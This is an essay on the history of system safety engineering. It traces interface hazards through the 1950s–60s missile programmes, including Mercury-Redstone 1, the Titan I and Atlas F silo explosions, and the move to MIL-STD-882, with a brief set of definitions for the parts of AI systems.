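# Interface hazards and system-level safety analysis, from ballistic missiles to AI systems

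## Components, interfaces and the missile programmes of the 1950s

System safety is the branch of engineering that identifies and controls the hazards of a whole system, from first concept to disposal. It developed in the United States through work on the intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) of the 1950s and early 1960s. Accounts of its origin usually focus on problems at the interfaces, where one team's equipment met another's.

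Leveson's *An Introduction to System Safety* says that nobody was specifically responsible for system safety while the Air Force was developing Atlas and Titan, its first two ICBMs. Each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for the reliability of their own component or subsystem, and many interface problems went unnoticed until it was too late. Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, wrote this in a short magazine article about half a century after the events, so the claim needs checking against individual cases. It also has a new application, because companies now assemble AI systems from separately developed models, software and outside services.

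### Reliable parts and safe systems

A component is a single part of a system, and a subsystem is a group of parts that one team designs and delivers as a unit, such as a missile's guidance or propulsion. An interface is any boundary across which two parts, people or organisations pass force, power, signals, data or responsibility. Integration is joining separately built parts into a working system.

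In *The Secret of Apollo*, a history of management in the American and European space programmes, Johnson gives seemingly trivial examples of interface problems, such as mismatched connectors, differing voltages and an emergency latch that takes too long to operate. He counts the order of operations as a kind of interface, and adds that some managers came to see interfaces as connections between organisations as well as between pieces of hardware. By the early 1960s systems engineers were writing interface control documents, agreed records of what each side of an interface must provide and may assume.

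In engineering, a part fails when it does not do what its specification says. Reliability is the probability that a part or system will meet its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety concerns losses, which include deaths, injuries, wrecked property, a lost mission and environmental damage. A hazard is a state of the system that, in unfavourable conditions, leads to a loss. An interface hazard arises from how parts interact, and it can exist even when each part meets its specification.

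Leveson illustrates the difference between reliability and safety with a spacecraft valve. An engineer can put the valve on a test bench, cycle it a few thousand times and state its reliability, but can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what it connects to. A valve that closes when it loses power protects the crew if it sits on a fuel line, but may burst a tank if it sits on the vent.

Reliability and safety can conflict. Raising a tank's burst pressure further above its working pressure makes ruptures less frequent, but Leveson notes that a rupture at the higher pressure may cause greater losses. Improving safety can also reduce reliability, since shutting a system down may be the right way to prevent a hazard but stops the system from doing its job.

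A designer can therefore do his own work without fault and still leave a hazard, unless somebody examines how the parts combine. Leveson finds that the early missile programmes lacked a system-level safety function, which is a named group or role with the duty and authority to analyse hazards across all parts and suppliers.

### How the Air Force built Atlas and Titan

Between the world wars the Army Air Corps bought aircraft in sequence. A contractor built a prototype, the Air Corps tested it and asked for changes, the contractor built a second version, and mass production began only after another round of tests. Johnson explains that missiles did not fit this practice because a few prototype aircraft can fly dozens or hundreds of times each, whereas every missile test uses up a missile. A missile programme therefore needs a production line before it can begin testing. The Air Force was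 also in a hurry. In May 1954 it made Atlas its highest development priority, and that August it put Major General Bernard Schriever in charge of a new missile organisation near Los Angeles.

Schriever called his method concurrency: research, design, production, testing and preparation for service overlapped instead of happening in sequence. Butz writes in *The USAF Missile Program, A Triumph of Orderly Engineering* (*Air Force/Space Digest*, 1964) that teams designed and tested most of a missile's subsystems simultaneously, each to a fixed deadline that might be years away. The same timetable covered the crews, the launch bases (including the underground silos) and the ground equipment used to store, fuel, lift, check and launch the missiles. Nobody could predict exactly what the finished missile would look like. A turbopump that vibrated more than its specification allowed could force changes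 in the engines, the structure and other equipment, even the nuclear warhead.

Many companies shared the work. Convair had been developing Atlas since 1946 and expected to become prime contractor, responsible for building, integrating and testing the whole vehicle. Schriever doubted that Convair had enough experience in guidance and electronics. He gave systems engineering and integration to a newly founded firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, and made Convair one of several associate contractors. The Atlas engines were Rocketdyne designs originally developed for the Navaho cruise missile. For some subsystems the Air Force hired a second contractor to work alongside the first, and by May 1955 it was also developing a second missile, the two-stage Titan, as a backup.

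One organisation therefore looked at the missile as a whole, which does not fit well with the simplest version of Leveson's account. Butz even writes that a single group controlled the design of each missile, including its flight and ground systems. He acknowledges that this was truer of Titan than of Atlas, which took over engines and other systems from earlier programmes.

Ramo-Wooldridge's early work included excellent system-level analysis, and it suggests that the group was looking for performance gains. Together with the Atomic Energy Commission, its engineers found a blunter nose cone that weighed about 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000, which cut the weight of the whole vehicle from 460,000 to 240,000 pounds and the number of engines from five to three. Butz praises the arrangement at length but mentions no group with a comparable duty to look for hazards. The two accounts are compatible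 if the Air Force centralised responsibility for performance and schedule and left safety to the individual designers.

Central direction also had gaps. Ramo-Wooldridge could issue binding technical directives, but its staff often preferred to persuade contractors in meetings and on visits. According to Johnson, many design changes were made with no legal or contractual record, and procurement officers later found many mismatches between the directives on file and what the contractors were doing. Johnson discusses this in connection with cost overruns, but it probably mattered for interfaces too, since an engineer on one side of a boundary can hardly allow for a change on the other side that nobody wrote down.

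In the fly-fix-fly method, engineers operate a system until it fails, fix the cause they find, and operate it again. This reveals a hazard only after a loss, which in a missile programme includes at least the missile.

Atlas failed at an alarming rate in the tests of 1956 and 1957. About six months before the missile was due to enter service, five in a row failed. Butz still thought the overall record was good, with more than 60 per cent of firings across all missile types successful by 1964. Some of the worst losses were silo explosions.

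### What the product of reliabilities leaves out

Making each engineer answer for his own part has a matching piece of arithmetic. Suppose that a system works only if all its parts work, and that the parts fail independently of one another. The reliability of the system is then the product of the reliabilities of the parts:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If a system needs ten independent parts to work, each with a reliability of 0.99, its reliability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The system fails in about one mission in ten even though each part fails in only one in a hundred, which is why missile builders worked so hard on component quality.

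Multiplying the reliabilities of the parts leaves out the interfaces between them. Ten parts can form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. If every pair is connected, and each part and each connection works with a probability of 0.99, the product has 55 factors instead of ten and equals 0.99⁵⁵, or about 0.575. Making all ten parts perfect would raise it only to 0.99⁴⁵, or about 0.636. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of parts, and twenty parts can form 190 pairs.

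These figures are exaggerated, because most parts in a real machine do not touch most others. Ten parts joined in a line have only nine connections, and if each part and connection has a 0.99 chance of working, the chance that all 19 work is 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.826. Real parts also do not fail independently. A rocket engine shakes every joint and electrical box in the vehicle at the same time, and Johnson describes vibration as one of the first problems that no single specialist could be responsible for.

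A more basic difficulty is that some interface hazards are design errors and have no failure rate, so better numbers do not help. If a design error makes a circuit stop the engine every time two contacts part in a certain way, a reliability of 0.99 does not describe it. Leveson points out that anyone who knew enough about such an error to give it a probability would do better to remove it.

The military users of the missiles also distrusted the simple product. In *What Reliability Means to SAC*, presented at a symposium on guided missile reliability in February 1960, Anderson (1960) told manufacturers how the Strategic Air Command, which would operate the ICBMs, arrived at its planning figures. He said the figure for overall operational reliability was "not simply the product of all applicable measured success ratios". His reasons did not concern interfaces, although the remark can look like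 an early statement of the interface problem.

Anderson worried that the measured ratios came from few firings under untypical conditions. Five successes in ten firings put the true reliability between 27 and 73 per cent with 80 per cent confidence, and ten successes in twenty give the same range with 95 per cent confidence. A missile developed in Florida and demonstrated in California might also perform differently in Wyoming. The number of missiles needed depended heavily on reliability. In his illustration, a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 targets required 400 surviving missiles of 80 per cent reliability, or 1,200 of 40 per cent.

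His talk is better evidence of how broadly the Air Force already defined the system. Besides propulsion, guidance and re-entry equipment, he listed propellant loading gear, erectors, shelter doors, consoles, cabling and the people who worked them. He also described three categories of testing: subsystems by themselves, then the integrated weapon with its ground equipment and facilities, then the whole system operated by its users. The second and third could reveal interface faults. However, the command could not yet launch from its operational sites and had to use the test ranges in California and Florida.

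### Mercury-Redstone 1

The NASA launch of Mercury-Redstone 1 in November 1960 illustrates an interface hazard. It was an unmanned test of the capsule that McDonnell was building for the first American astronauts. Its rocket was a modified Redstone, an Army missile with a fairly long record. NASA counts 37 Redstone firings between August 1953 and November 1958, 13 of which had some kind of malfunction.

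*MR-1*, a chapter of NASA's history of the project, sets out the sequence. The engine ignited on schedule at 9 a.m. on 21 November. The rocket rose at most four or five inches, the engine stopped, and the rocket settled back on its fins. The escape tower, a small rocket on top of the capsule meant to pull it clear in an emergency, then shot up to 4,000 feet and left the capsule behind. Three seconds later the parachutes began to come out and fell beside the rocket. A separate NASA chronology puts the lift-off at only about one inch and gives the cause as a premature loss of electrical ground power.

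Two days after the launch the investigators had a more exact explanation. A plug in the rocket's tail pulled out after about an inch of travel. It had two prongs, one designed to part about half an inch before the other, and on this launch the interval between them was 21 milliseconds. If one prong parted first while the rocket had no electrical ground, the circuit allowed a relay to close and send the normal engine cutoff signal. The 21 milliseconds was apparently just long enough for this to happen. The capsule therefore received a signal meant for the end of a successful burn, about 140 seconds into the flight. Its equipment ran the normal sequence for that signal and jettisoned the escape tower, whereas an abort signal would have made the tower carry the capsule away.

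Earlier Redstones did not have this problem because they were lighter. The Mercury version had a longer tank, so it left the pad more slowly, and the interval between the two prongs disconnecting was longer. On the lighter missile, that interval was too short for the relay to close. (The memo in the history has "sufficient" here, but the argument works only with "insufficient".) Checks before launch could not have exposed the fault, because the relay behaved this way only when the rocket had no ground connection.

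No part in this sequence had broken. The prongs separated in the intended order, the relay closed as its circuit allowed, and the capsule engineers were pleased with how their sequencing equipment had worked. A change to the fuel tank had altered the timing at a plug in the tail. This was arguably an ordinary design error in the booster, which the Redstone engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center could have found without help. To find it, they would have had to consider the vehicle's weight, the plug and the relay together.

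The memo described the explanation as a theory that Marshall's engineers in Huntsville had yet to confirm. Based on this theory, engineers added a ground cable long enough to keep the rocket grounded until every plug was out, and they changed the circuit so that a cutoff signal could not reach the capsule in the first 130 seconds. The repeat flight on 19 December succeeded.

The hours after the shutdown also show how a hazard can exist without causing a loss. The rocket stood on its pad with the destruct system armed, and nobody could disarm it until the batteries ran down the next morning. The main parachute still hung from the capsule, and a strong wind could have caught it and blown the rocket over. The forecast was good, and the rocket stayed upright.

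Connectors between rocket and ground also caused trouble elsewhere. Johnson traces the failure of the lunar probe Ranger 6 to propellant that flashed outside the launcher's first stage and shorted some badly encased pins on one of these connectors. The circuit ran through to the spacecraft, which failed three days later as it neared the Moon.

An earlier Mercury loss may also have begun at an interface, though the evidence is weaker. In July 1960 Mercury-Atlas 1 flew normally for about 57 seconds and was destroyed at 59. The vehicle carried too few instruments to show the exact cause, but after months of tests the engineers concluded that the trouble had begun where the capsule joined the Atlas, and they stiffened the adapter there. By late August the coordination panel for the organisations on the two sides had spent 29 days in meetings, and a review that month, cited in the NASA chronology,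 found their exchange of information excellent. Exchanging information is different from searching for hazards, but there is too little evidence to know whether a search would have found this one.

### The parts of an AI system

AI systems also consist of separately built parts, often from different companies. A model is the trained neural network without the software around it. A scaffold, often called a harness, is the software that prompts the model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. A tool is an outside program or data source, such as a search engine or an e-mail account, that the model can call through the scaffold. An AI agent is a model, a scaffold and tools that together carry out multi-step tasks. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching real systems.

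## Silo explosions and launch failures in the Titan I and Atlas F programmes

Between December 1960 and May 1964, explosions destroyed one Titan I silo and four Atlas F silos, along with the missile in each. Nobody was hurt. The claim that early missiles failed at their interfaces rests largely on these losses and on some launch failures from the same period. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, uses them to explain why the Air Force stopped relying on fly-fix-fly and adopted system safety.

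### Loading and unloading a missile in its silo

Atlas F and Titan I missiles stood upright underground with their fuel, a kerosene called RP-1, already on board. The other propellant, liquid oxygen at about minus 297 degrees Fahrenheit, boils away quickly, so crews kept it in insulated tanks and pumped it into the missile just before launch. *LOX and RP-1* (Simpson, 2006), an article in a newsletter for former Air Force missile crews, explains that loading the oxygen could take eight to ten minutes. A lift then raised the loaded missile and its platform, which together weighed over 550,000 pounds, more than 100 feet to the surface. The crew could not add more oxygen there, and fairly soon had to either launch the missile or lower and drain it.

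Crews practised all this in a propellant loading exercise. For an Atlas F, they removed the warhead and explosive devices and locked the missile to its platform. They loaded 18,600 gallons of liquid oxygen above the 12,000 gallons of fuel, raised the missile, simulated a launch and lowered it again. Strategic Air Command at first wanted ten exercises in a row on every missile, with the last two successful. It settled for two consecutive successes because ten exercises would have taken too long.

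In a real launch the missile would have left the silo, but in an exercise the lift had to lower it again fully loaded, and the oxygen had to flow back out through the pipes. The Titan I and the first of the four Atlas F missiles blew up during these extra steps.

### The Titan I at Vandenberg

The Air Force built a single silo at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to check that the Titan I's ground equipment was compatible. According to the Cape Canaveral Space Force Museum's *VAFB Operational Silo Test Facility (OSTF)*, construction began in June 1958 and the missile, VS-2, went in on 16 October 1960. On 3 December a crew loaded it with both propellants ahead of a test launch. Simpson writes that they were lowering it back into the silo when the braking unit failed. The missile fell to the bottom and exploded. The Air Force never repaired the silo.

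Leveson quotes a different explanation from a system safety handbook that the Air Force's Space Division issued in January 1984. According to the handbook, the designers of a silo lift had planned its counterweights only to raise a fuelled missile for firing. They had not considered that a crew not "firing in anger" would need to lower the missile again and remove the fuel. On the first attempt to lower one, the drive held until the last five feet, when the missile dropped. The explosion widened the silo from 40 feet to about 100.

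The handbook passage does not name the missile. Leveson introduces it as a description of the Atlas F explosions, but it is almost certainly about the Titan I. David Stumpf, a missile historian writing for the Air Force Historical Foundation (2025), gives the inside diameter of a Titan I silo as 40 feet. None of the four Atlas F accidents began with a missile dropping on its way down. The nearest match is a three-foot fall in March 1964, but that lift had jammed on the way up, and crews at the site had already attempted seven exercises.

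The brake and the counterweights could both have been to blame. On a lift with counterweights, the drive and brake hold the difference in weight between the load and the counterweights. If the designers considered only the upward trip, the brake may have given way under a load it was not designed to hold. That would be an interface hazard between the lift and the order of operations, which Johnson counts as a kind of interface. A faulty brake that gave way under its proper load would be a component failure. Neither Simpson nor the quoted handbook passage gives the brake's rating, and the museum's brief entry puts the explosion before the fall, so the evidence is too thin to classify this loss.

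The problem was evidently solved before the operational sites opened. Simpson recalls contractors demonstrating a finished Titan I site by raising all three of its missiles, full of fuel and oxygen.

### Walker site 1, June 1963

The four Atlas F explosions are better documented. In July and August 1964 the Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee questioned officers and staff from General Dynamics, which owned Convair. Simpson took much of his account from the published hearings, *Series of Explosions of Air Force's Atlas F Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1964). Three of the sites belonged to Walker Air Force Base in New Mexico, and the fourth to Altus in Oklahoma.

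On 1 June 1963 a crew at Walker's site 1 ran the first exercise there since the contractor handed the site over shortly before the Cuban missile crisis. The exercise went well, and the crew lowered the missile and began draining the oxygen at about 6:05 p.m. The drain valve should have stayed fully open for 45 minutes, but after twelve minutes its indicator moved to an intermediate position. It returned to normal at 6:22 and moved again two minutes later. Technicians went to look, but pressure inside the silo was holding the last door shut. At about the same time, a camera showed sparks. Power failed at 6:28, and the silo exploded.

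The investigating board offered two possible causes. Traces of hydrocarbons in the liquid oxygen could have started a fire, and at the time nobody had to test the oxygen at the site before an exercise. Alternatively, a broken bolt in the oxygen filter could have let the filter element move and rub until it ignited. Investigators found broken bolts, but the explosion itself may have broken them.

The board could not decide whether a broken bolt or contaminated oxygen caused the loss, so the loss cannot be firmly classified. A broken bolt would make it a component failure. Contaminated oxygen would point to a gap in procedure, and arguably to an interface problem, since the oxygen passed from storage into the missile without being checked for contamination. The Air Force responded by requiring an oxygen sample before each exercise.

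### Walker site 5, February 1964

The accident at Walker's site 5 on 13 February 1964 is the clearest example of an interface hazard among the five. The crew were performing the last of five exercises in a Strategic Air Command inspection. The fuel lines under the platform should have drained just before it rose, but fuel remained in them. As the platform pulled away from its connections, between 5 and 50 gallons poured into the silo. The missile reached the surface at 10:21 a.m., and a minute later the inspectors judged the exercise a success. The crew kept the missile there while they investigated the spill.

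In *579th SMS*, crew member Allan Kane (1999) recalls watching the silo cameras that morning and seeing the liquid fall. The crew worried that kerosene had reached the oxygen pipes, because liquid oxygen and kerosene form a gel that explodes at a slight shock. Draining the missile through those pipes could therefore have destroyed it. No emergency checklist covered the situation, so the crew improvised some of the procedure.

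At 10:31 a senior officer ordered them to switch off the "nonessential" electrical supply. Kane remembered that this was to prevent sparks, since the supply fed ordinary sockets in the silo. Simpson identifies the officer as the squadron commander, acting on advice from a crew of evaluators.

The same supply ran the main exhaust fan, the pump for the water-fog fire system and the pumps that cooled the diesel generators. The generator in use overheated. The board concluded that fuel vapour mixed with the generator's hot exhaust and caught fire, and that the fire burned wires in the control equipment on level 3 of the silo. The damage opened the missile's main oxygen valve. Two maintenance men working on the platform saw the oxygen gushing out and fled. The silo exploded soon afterwards, at 11:00 by Simpson's account, although Kane noted that the control-room clock had stopped at 11:10.

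Kane had heard a slightly different explanation, which he presented as speculation. In his version, the exhaust fan stopped, vapour built up in the exhaust ducting and exploded, and flying metal cut the nearby wiring between the silo and the control room. In both versions, switching off the power made an explosion more likely, and damaged wires opened a valve that should have stayed shut.

Kane wrote that none of the crew had fully understood what switching off the supply meant. Thirty-five years later he still could not explain why the generator had slowed down, and wondered whether it had drawn in bad air. It probably slowed because it had lost its cooling water. Kane had trained on the equipment and worked at the site, but apparently never learned that the switch controlled the cooling pumps.

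The board blamed the commander for his order but also found design faults in the wiring panel and the fuel drain line, so the explanation includes both a management decision and an interface hazard. The order was dangerous because of what designers had connected to the switch, and because wiring damage could send the oxygen valve a signal to open. Afterwards, crews had to drain the fuel line by hand for 20 minutes before an exercise, and engineers designed a valve to stop the line leaking. Both changes dealt with the fuel spill, and Simpson lists no change to the electrical supply. This is a typical limitation of fly-fix-fly, because engineers may remove the event that started an accident but leave the dangerous connections in place.

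### Walker site 2, March 1964

Less than four weeks later, on 9 March, Walker lost another silo, at site 2, where all seven earlier exercises had failed. The countdown began at 1 p.m. and went normally until 1:12, when the platform stopped after rising about three feet. An alarm signalled a possible oxygen leak in the silo. The crew ordered the missile back down, but the lift did not respond.

As liquid oxygen warms, it turns to gas and raises the pressure in the tank. A boil-off valve could release this gas, but the commander of the evaluation crew kept it closed because the silo already contained too much oxygen. A team went in to repair the lift. At 2:39 the pressure exceeded 30 pounds per square inch, and the valve opened automatically, throwing out gas and extremely cold liquid. The liquid struck the steel cables that held up the platform and broke them. The loaded missile fell three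 feet, and the wall between its fuel and oxygen tanks ruptured. The repair team had already noticed the rising oxygen and left. The first of two explosions came at 2:53.

The board found that the basic cause was an error of judgement. If the crew had opened the valve earlier, the pressure would have stayed at a safe level and maintenance staff could have repaired the lift. However, the crew had a sensible reason to keep it closed, because venting would have added oxygen to a silo already at risk of fire. To choose correctly, they needed to know what a sudden release from the missile could do to the lift.

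The jammed lift was a component failure, and the board considered the decision about the valve a human error. The valve itself relieved excess pressure, as its designers presumably intended. The silo was lost because oxygen from the missile could reach the cables holding it up, so "interface hazard" describes the accident at least as well as "human error" does.

### Altus site 6, May 1964

The last explosion took place on 14 May 1964 at Altus site 6, where a major modification programme called Red Heat had just finished. It happened during an exercise that AllThingsAtlas Historical Center's *577th SMS* describes as a test before General Dynamics returned the site to the Air Force. An Air Force crew sat at the console while the contractor supervised.

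Oxygen loading began at 11:05 a.m. Four minutes later sensors detected high oxygen in the silo. The crew stopped and began to drain the missile. When the fire alarm sounded, they turned on the water-fog system, but no water came out because a valve failed to open. Two men who entered the silo saw fire in the exhaust ducts. At 11:38 the crew began opening the silo doors by hand so that they could use a fan mounted on a truck. The first of three explosions followed ten minutes later. The explosions tore the 75-ton concrete doors off their hinges and threw them about 20 feet.

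Investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but they thought the most likely one was a misalignment of two oxygen connections at the base of the platform, where the silo's supply pipe met the missile's pipe. The connections separated when the platform rose and had to line up again when it returned. The contractor had noticed alignment problems during the modification work but recorded them as corrected.

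This was an interface accident in the everyday sense, because two physical parts were misaligned where they connected and two organisations were in the middle of a handover. It is less clearly a case of sound parts combining to create a hazard, because a misaligned connection presumably did not meet its own specification. The stuck fog valve was an ordinary component failure, and it deprived the crew of their best chance of putting out the fire.

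### Launch failures and wrong connections

The 1984 handbook attributes launch failures to reversed gyros, reversed electrical plugs, skipped steps in procedures, and managers' decisions to continue despite warning signs because the schedule was tight. The passage Leveson quotes gives no missile numbers, dates or totals.

A reversed gyro is an assembly mistake that becomes an interface hazard. A gyro measures how a missile is turning, and the control system steers against the turn. If a technician installs the gyro backwards, the steering adds to the turn it should correct, even though the gyro and the steering equipment may both work perfectly. The skipped steps are failures of procedure, and the decisions to continue need no explanation.

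Plugs can cause the same kind of failure when each fits the other's socket. Cooper (1961), in *Human-Initiated Failures and Malfunction Reporting*, describes a technician who misconnected two identical, adjacent receptacles. The mistake damaged a missile and caused a launch to be scrubbed, but nothing in the failure reports indicated the wrong connections. Cooper, an engineering psychologist at Northrop, pointed out that without a special search, the people responsible might never have known the design needed changing.

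The handbook passage includes two more silo accidents. In the first, a single fault in a hydraulic system dropped a 120-ton door and killed five people, which was a component failure. Leveson again places this under Atlas F, but the weight is closer to that of a Titan I door, for which Stumpf gives both 102 and 115 tons. Simpson knew of no deaths in the major accidents after the Air Force began operating the missiles, so the door probably fell while a site was under construction. In the second, managers continued a test against a safety engineer's advice while oxygen levels were dangerously high, and the resulting fire destroyed a missile. That accident resulted from a management decision, and its details do not closely match any of the four Atlas F explosions.

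In October 1960 an oxygen sensing line failed at a connector designed to separate at lift-off, because the connector had overheated. AllThingsAtlas Historical Center's *Atlas Missile 81D* links this failure to excess pressure in the oxygen tank. In March 1963 the heat shield on a hydraulic connector failed at lift-off, and the missile lost hydraulic fluid and tumbled, according to AllThingsAtlas Historical Center's *Atlas Missile 46D*. Both failed parts were at the boundary between the missile and its ground equipment. How to classify each loss depends on whether the part failed below or above its specified temperature, and these short launch records do not include that information.

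Other launches and tests had similar trouble. In February 1963, during the first launch of a Titan II from inside a silo, the cables connecting the missile to the silo tore out wiring as it rose and cut power to its guidance system. That May, a gas bubble in the system for filling and draining an Atlas-Agena rocket shook loose a connection inside the vehicle. Day explains in *Not a bang, but a whimper* that the Atlas relied on internal pressure for its strength, and this one collapsed on its pad.

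Some accidents were simple component failures. In April 1964, a stuck valve kept one engine of an Atlas F from starting, and the missile fell over and exploded (AllThingsAtlas Historical Center, *Atlas Missile 3F*). A set of accidents chosen to illustrate interface problems would leave this one out.

### Sorting the silo losses

The table separates component failures, human decisions, and interfaces between parts or organisations. Several accidents belong in more than one column.

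| Silo and date | What met at the point of failure | Failed component | Procedure or decision | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan I, Vandenberg, 3 December 1960 | Lift design and the need to lower a full missile | Brake, according to Simpson | Planning may have covered only the upward trip | Interface hazard or component failure; evidence too thin |
| Atlas F, Walker site 1, 1 June 1963 | Stored oxygen and the missile's oxygen system | Possibly a filter bolt | No required oxygen test | Unresolved |
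| Atlas F, Walker site 5, 13 February 1964 | Power supply, cooling, ventilation and the oxygen valve | None clearly identified; the fuel line failed to drain | Order to switch off the supply | Interface hazard, triggered by a management decision |
| Atlas F, Walker site 2, 9 March 1964 | Missile oxygen release and lift cables | Lift mechanism | Decision to keep the boil-off valve closed | Interface hazard, together with component failure and human error |
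| Atlas F, Altus site 6, 14 May 1964 | Silo and missile oxygen pipes; contractor and Air Force | Fog-system valve | Records showed the alignment problem as corrected | Probable fault at an interface |

Interfaces clearly contributed to the losses at Walker sites 5 and 2, probably to the one at Altus, and possibly to the other two. None of the five is as clear an example as Mercury-Redstone 1, where the wrong signal reached the capsule although no part had broken. In the silos, something usually leaked, jammed or failed first, and connections between systems then turned a limited fault into the loss of a missile and a silo.

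More reliable components would therefore have prevented some of these accidents. A lift that did not jam would have saved site 2, and a working fog system might have saved site 6. This does not refute the interface claim, because a design that destroys a silo whenever a lift jams is still hazardous. But reliability engineers and system safety engineers could each have used the same accident to argue for their own methods.

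The dates also fit poorly with the standard account. Leveson dates the Air Force's first system safety specification to 1962, so the Atlas F explosions of 1963 and 1964 cannot have prompted it, although the Titan I loss could have. She also writes, citing a 1971 textbook, that the cost of correcting the deficiencies led the Air Force to retire the whole weapon system and speed up Minuteman. According to Stumpf, however, the phase-out of Atlas and Titan I was announced on 24 May 1963, eight days before the first Atlas F explosion, because Titan II and Minuteman could respond much faster. The accidents may still have hastened the end of Atlas F. Simpson reports that at the time of the 1964 hearings the Air Force expected to keep the missile for a while, but soon afterwards scheduled its retirement for mid-1965.

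### What the period studies counted

Cooper's article contains one of the largest counts of failures from the period, but he was studying human error, not interfaces. He reported on 3,829 equipment malfunctions during launch and launch preparations for seven missile systems. He also had 419 reports of unscheduled holds, or interruptions to a countdown, from two of those systems.

Analysts called a malfunction human-initiated if a person was clearly part of the immediate chain of events that led to it. They looked for descriptions such as "reversed leads", a wrong or missing part, or incorrect torque. When they were in doubt and found no supporting evidence, they attributed the malfunction to equipment. By this cautious test, people initiated 39 per cent of the malfunctions, ranging from 20 to 53 per cent by system, and 20 per cent of the holds.

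Analysts identified 322 human-initiated malfunctions in one missile system and 193 in another, but the technicians who filled in the original reports had labelled only three of those 515 as human error. Cooper believed that people avoided incriminating themselves and their co-workers. The forms also made this easy, because technicians had to give extensive details about the failed part and sometimes submit the part with the report.

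The available codes mixed causes, symptoms and conditions. In Cooper's example, a man breaks a tube, so an amplifier gives a weak output. The person reporting this could correctly choose "human error", "broken tube" or "low emission".

Cooper also described a comparison between written reports and interviews with more than 50 workers and supervisors on one missile system. The interviewers asked about difficult tasks, near misses and communication problems as well as failures. The written reports pointed mainly to faulty construction and hardly mentioned design. In the interviews, faulty operations were the most common problem, and design problems made up a sizeable share. The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because many workers might describe a memorable accident that had only one written report. Even so, the method of collecting reports changed which problem looked most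 urgent.

None of these classifications had an interface category. Reversed leads would count as human-initiated, but so would a badly tightened bolt inside a single component. A timing conflict between two automatic circuits would count as an equipment malfunction. Some interface problems are therefore in the 39 per cent and others in the remaining 61, so neither figure is an upper or lower limit on their number. Most of the malfunctions were much less serious than the loss of a missile.

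The organisation of the programmes encouraged this way of counting. General Dynamics, General Electric, ITT Kellogg and Rocketdyne each used their own failure-report forms for Atlas F. Convair Astronautics arranged part of an Atlas failure investigation under separate headings for propulsion, pneumatic and hydraulic systems. This helps specialists examine their own equipment, but it leaves no obvious heading for a fault between two systems.

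By 1963 engineers were also studying test data specifically for safety. *Engineering Safety into Missile-Space Systems* (Gordon, 1964) cites an evaluation of missile test data by Peters and Hall from March 1963. Gordon wrote that "costly missile mishap experience" had made the need for system safety apparent. This supports the link between accidents and the new discipline, but "mishap" covers failed parts and bad decisions as well as interface problems.

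Leveson's own summary is similarly broad. She writes that investigators traced a "large percentage" of early aerospace accidents to deficiencies in design, operations and management. She gives no number, and a serious design mistake can lie within one component and involve no interface.

Stumpf counts 48 fully successful Titan I flights out of 67, or 72 per cent, but subtracting his separate figures for failures and partial successes from 67 leaves only 46. Neither total shows why the other flights failed.

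The claim that many failures arose at interfaces is therefore fair if "many" means several serious and reasonably well-documented cases. It is much weaker as a claim about proportions, and these accident records and malfunction counts do not support "most". Interface faults may have been common but hard to see in the statistics, as Cooper's misconnected plugs suggest. To count them, investigators would have had to record what each failed part was connected to and what the people on the other side of the connection had assumed, but the forms of the time mainly had space for the name and serial number of the part that broke.

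## Minuteman and the first system safety requirements

Minuteman was the solid-fuel ICBM that replaced Atlas and Titan I. Like them, it was built by many companies. Thiokol built the first stage, Aerojet the second and Hercules the third (Air Force Magazine, 1962), and other contractors supplied the guidance, the re-entry vehicle and the ground electronics.

Leveson calls Minuteman the first weapon system with "a contractual, formal, disciplined system safety program". Companies had to deliver hazard analyses on a schedule, much as they delivered hardware, and one company had to combine the analyses.

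### From a missile specification to a military standard

In 1962, the Ballistic Systems Division, which then ran the Air Force's ICBM development, issued Exhibit 62-41, the first military specification for system safety. Safety analysis of Minuteman had already begun. Gordon cites a March 1962 Boeing safety report on the first version of the system, WS-133A, and a set of safety criteria from that September for the next version, WS-133B.

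In 1963 the Air Force extended the requirement beyond ballistic missiles with a second specification, MIL-S-38130. An article in *Aerospace Safety Magazine*, cited by Gordon, called it "a safety milestone". According to Leveson, the Army adopted system safety because it was losing many people in helicopter accidents, and the Navy followed. In 1966 the Department of Defense required a system safety programme in every development or modification contract, except for the Navy's submarine reactors, because they already had their own approach.

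The three services got a common standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. The government's catalogue entry for the Defense Department's *System safety program for systems and associated subsystems and equipment, requirements for* (1969) lists only 18 pages of main text and gives the date as 15 July, although Leveson gives June. According to the scope statement in NPFC's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1969), a record from the Navy's publications centre, the standard covers ships, vehicles, aircraft, missiles, spacecraft, electronics and munitions. It also includes guidelines for writing a system safety program plan, in which a contractor sets out how it will do the work.

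A clause in a later edition of the standard, *System Safety Program Requirements*, makes the contractor's program manager, who usually also answers for cost and delivery dates, responsible for directing the safety programme. The manager must see that people identify hazards and either remove them or keep the risk within agreed limits. Safety specialists were therefore not the final judges of a design, but the 1993 edition, *MIL STD 882C*, gave them a recognised position from which to argue by defining separate roles for a system safety manager, system safety engineers and a system safety group. A Department of Defense instruction called for the highest possible degree of safety "consistent with mission requirements and cost effectiveness", which allowed a manager to accept a hazard.

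In 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry abolished military standards, including the system safety standard MIL-STD-882, in favour of commercial ones. No commercial standard for system safety existed, so the Defense Department later readopted MIL-STD-882, in what Leveson considers a watered-down form.

### Four layers of hazard analysis

MIL-STD-882 divides hazard analysis into layers. The table illustrates each layer with a hazard from the Atlas F and Titan I silos, although nobody had carried out these analyses on those silos.

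| Analysis | When engineers do it | What they examine | Example from the silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | At the concept stage, before detailed design | The main hazards of the basic idea | Pumping liquid oxygen into a missile full of kerosene inside a closed silo |
| Subsystem | While each supplier designs its equipment | Faults inside one subsystem and their effects | A filter bolt that might break in the oxygen system |
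| System | As the subsystem designs come together, and after changes | Interfaces and combined effects | A "nonessential" power supply that ran the cooling pumps and the exhaust fan |
| Operating | Before crews test, maintain or use the system | People, procedures and equipment together | Lowering a fully loaded missile after an exercise |

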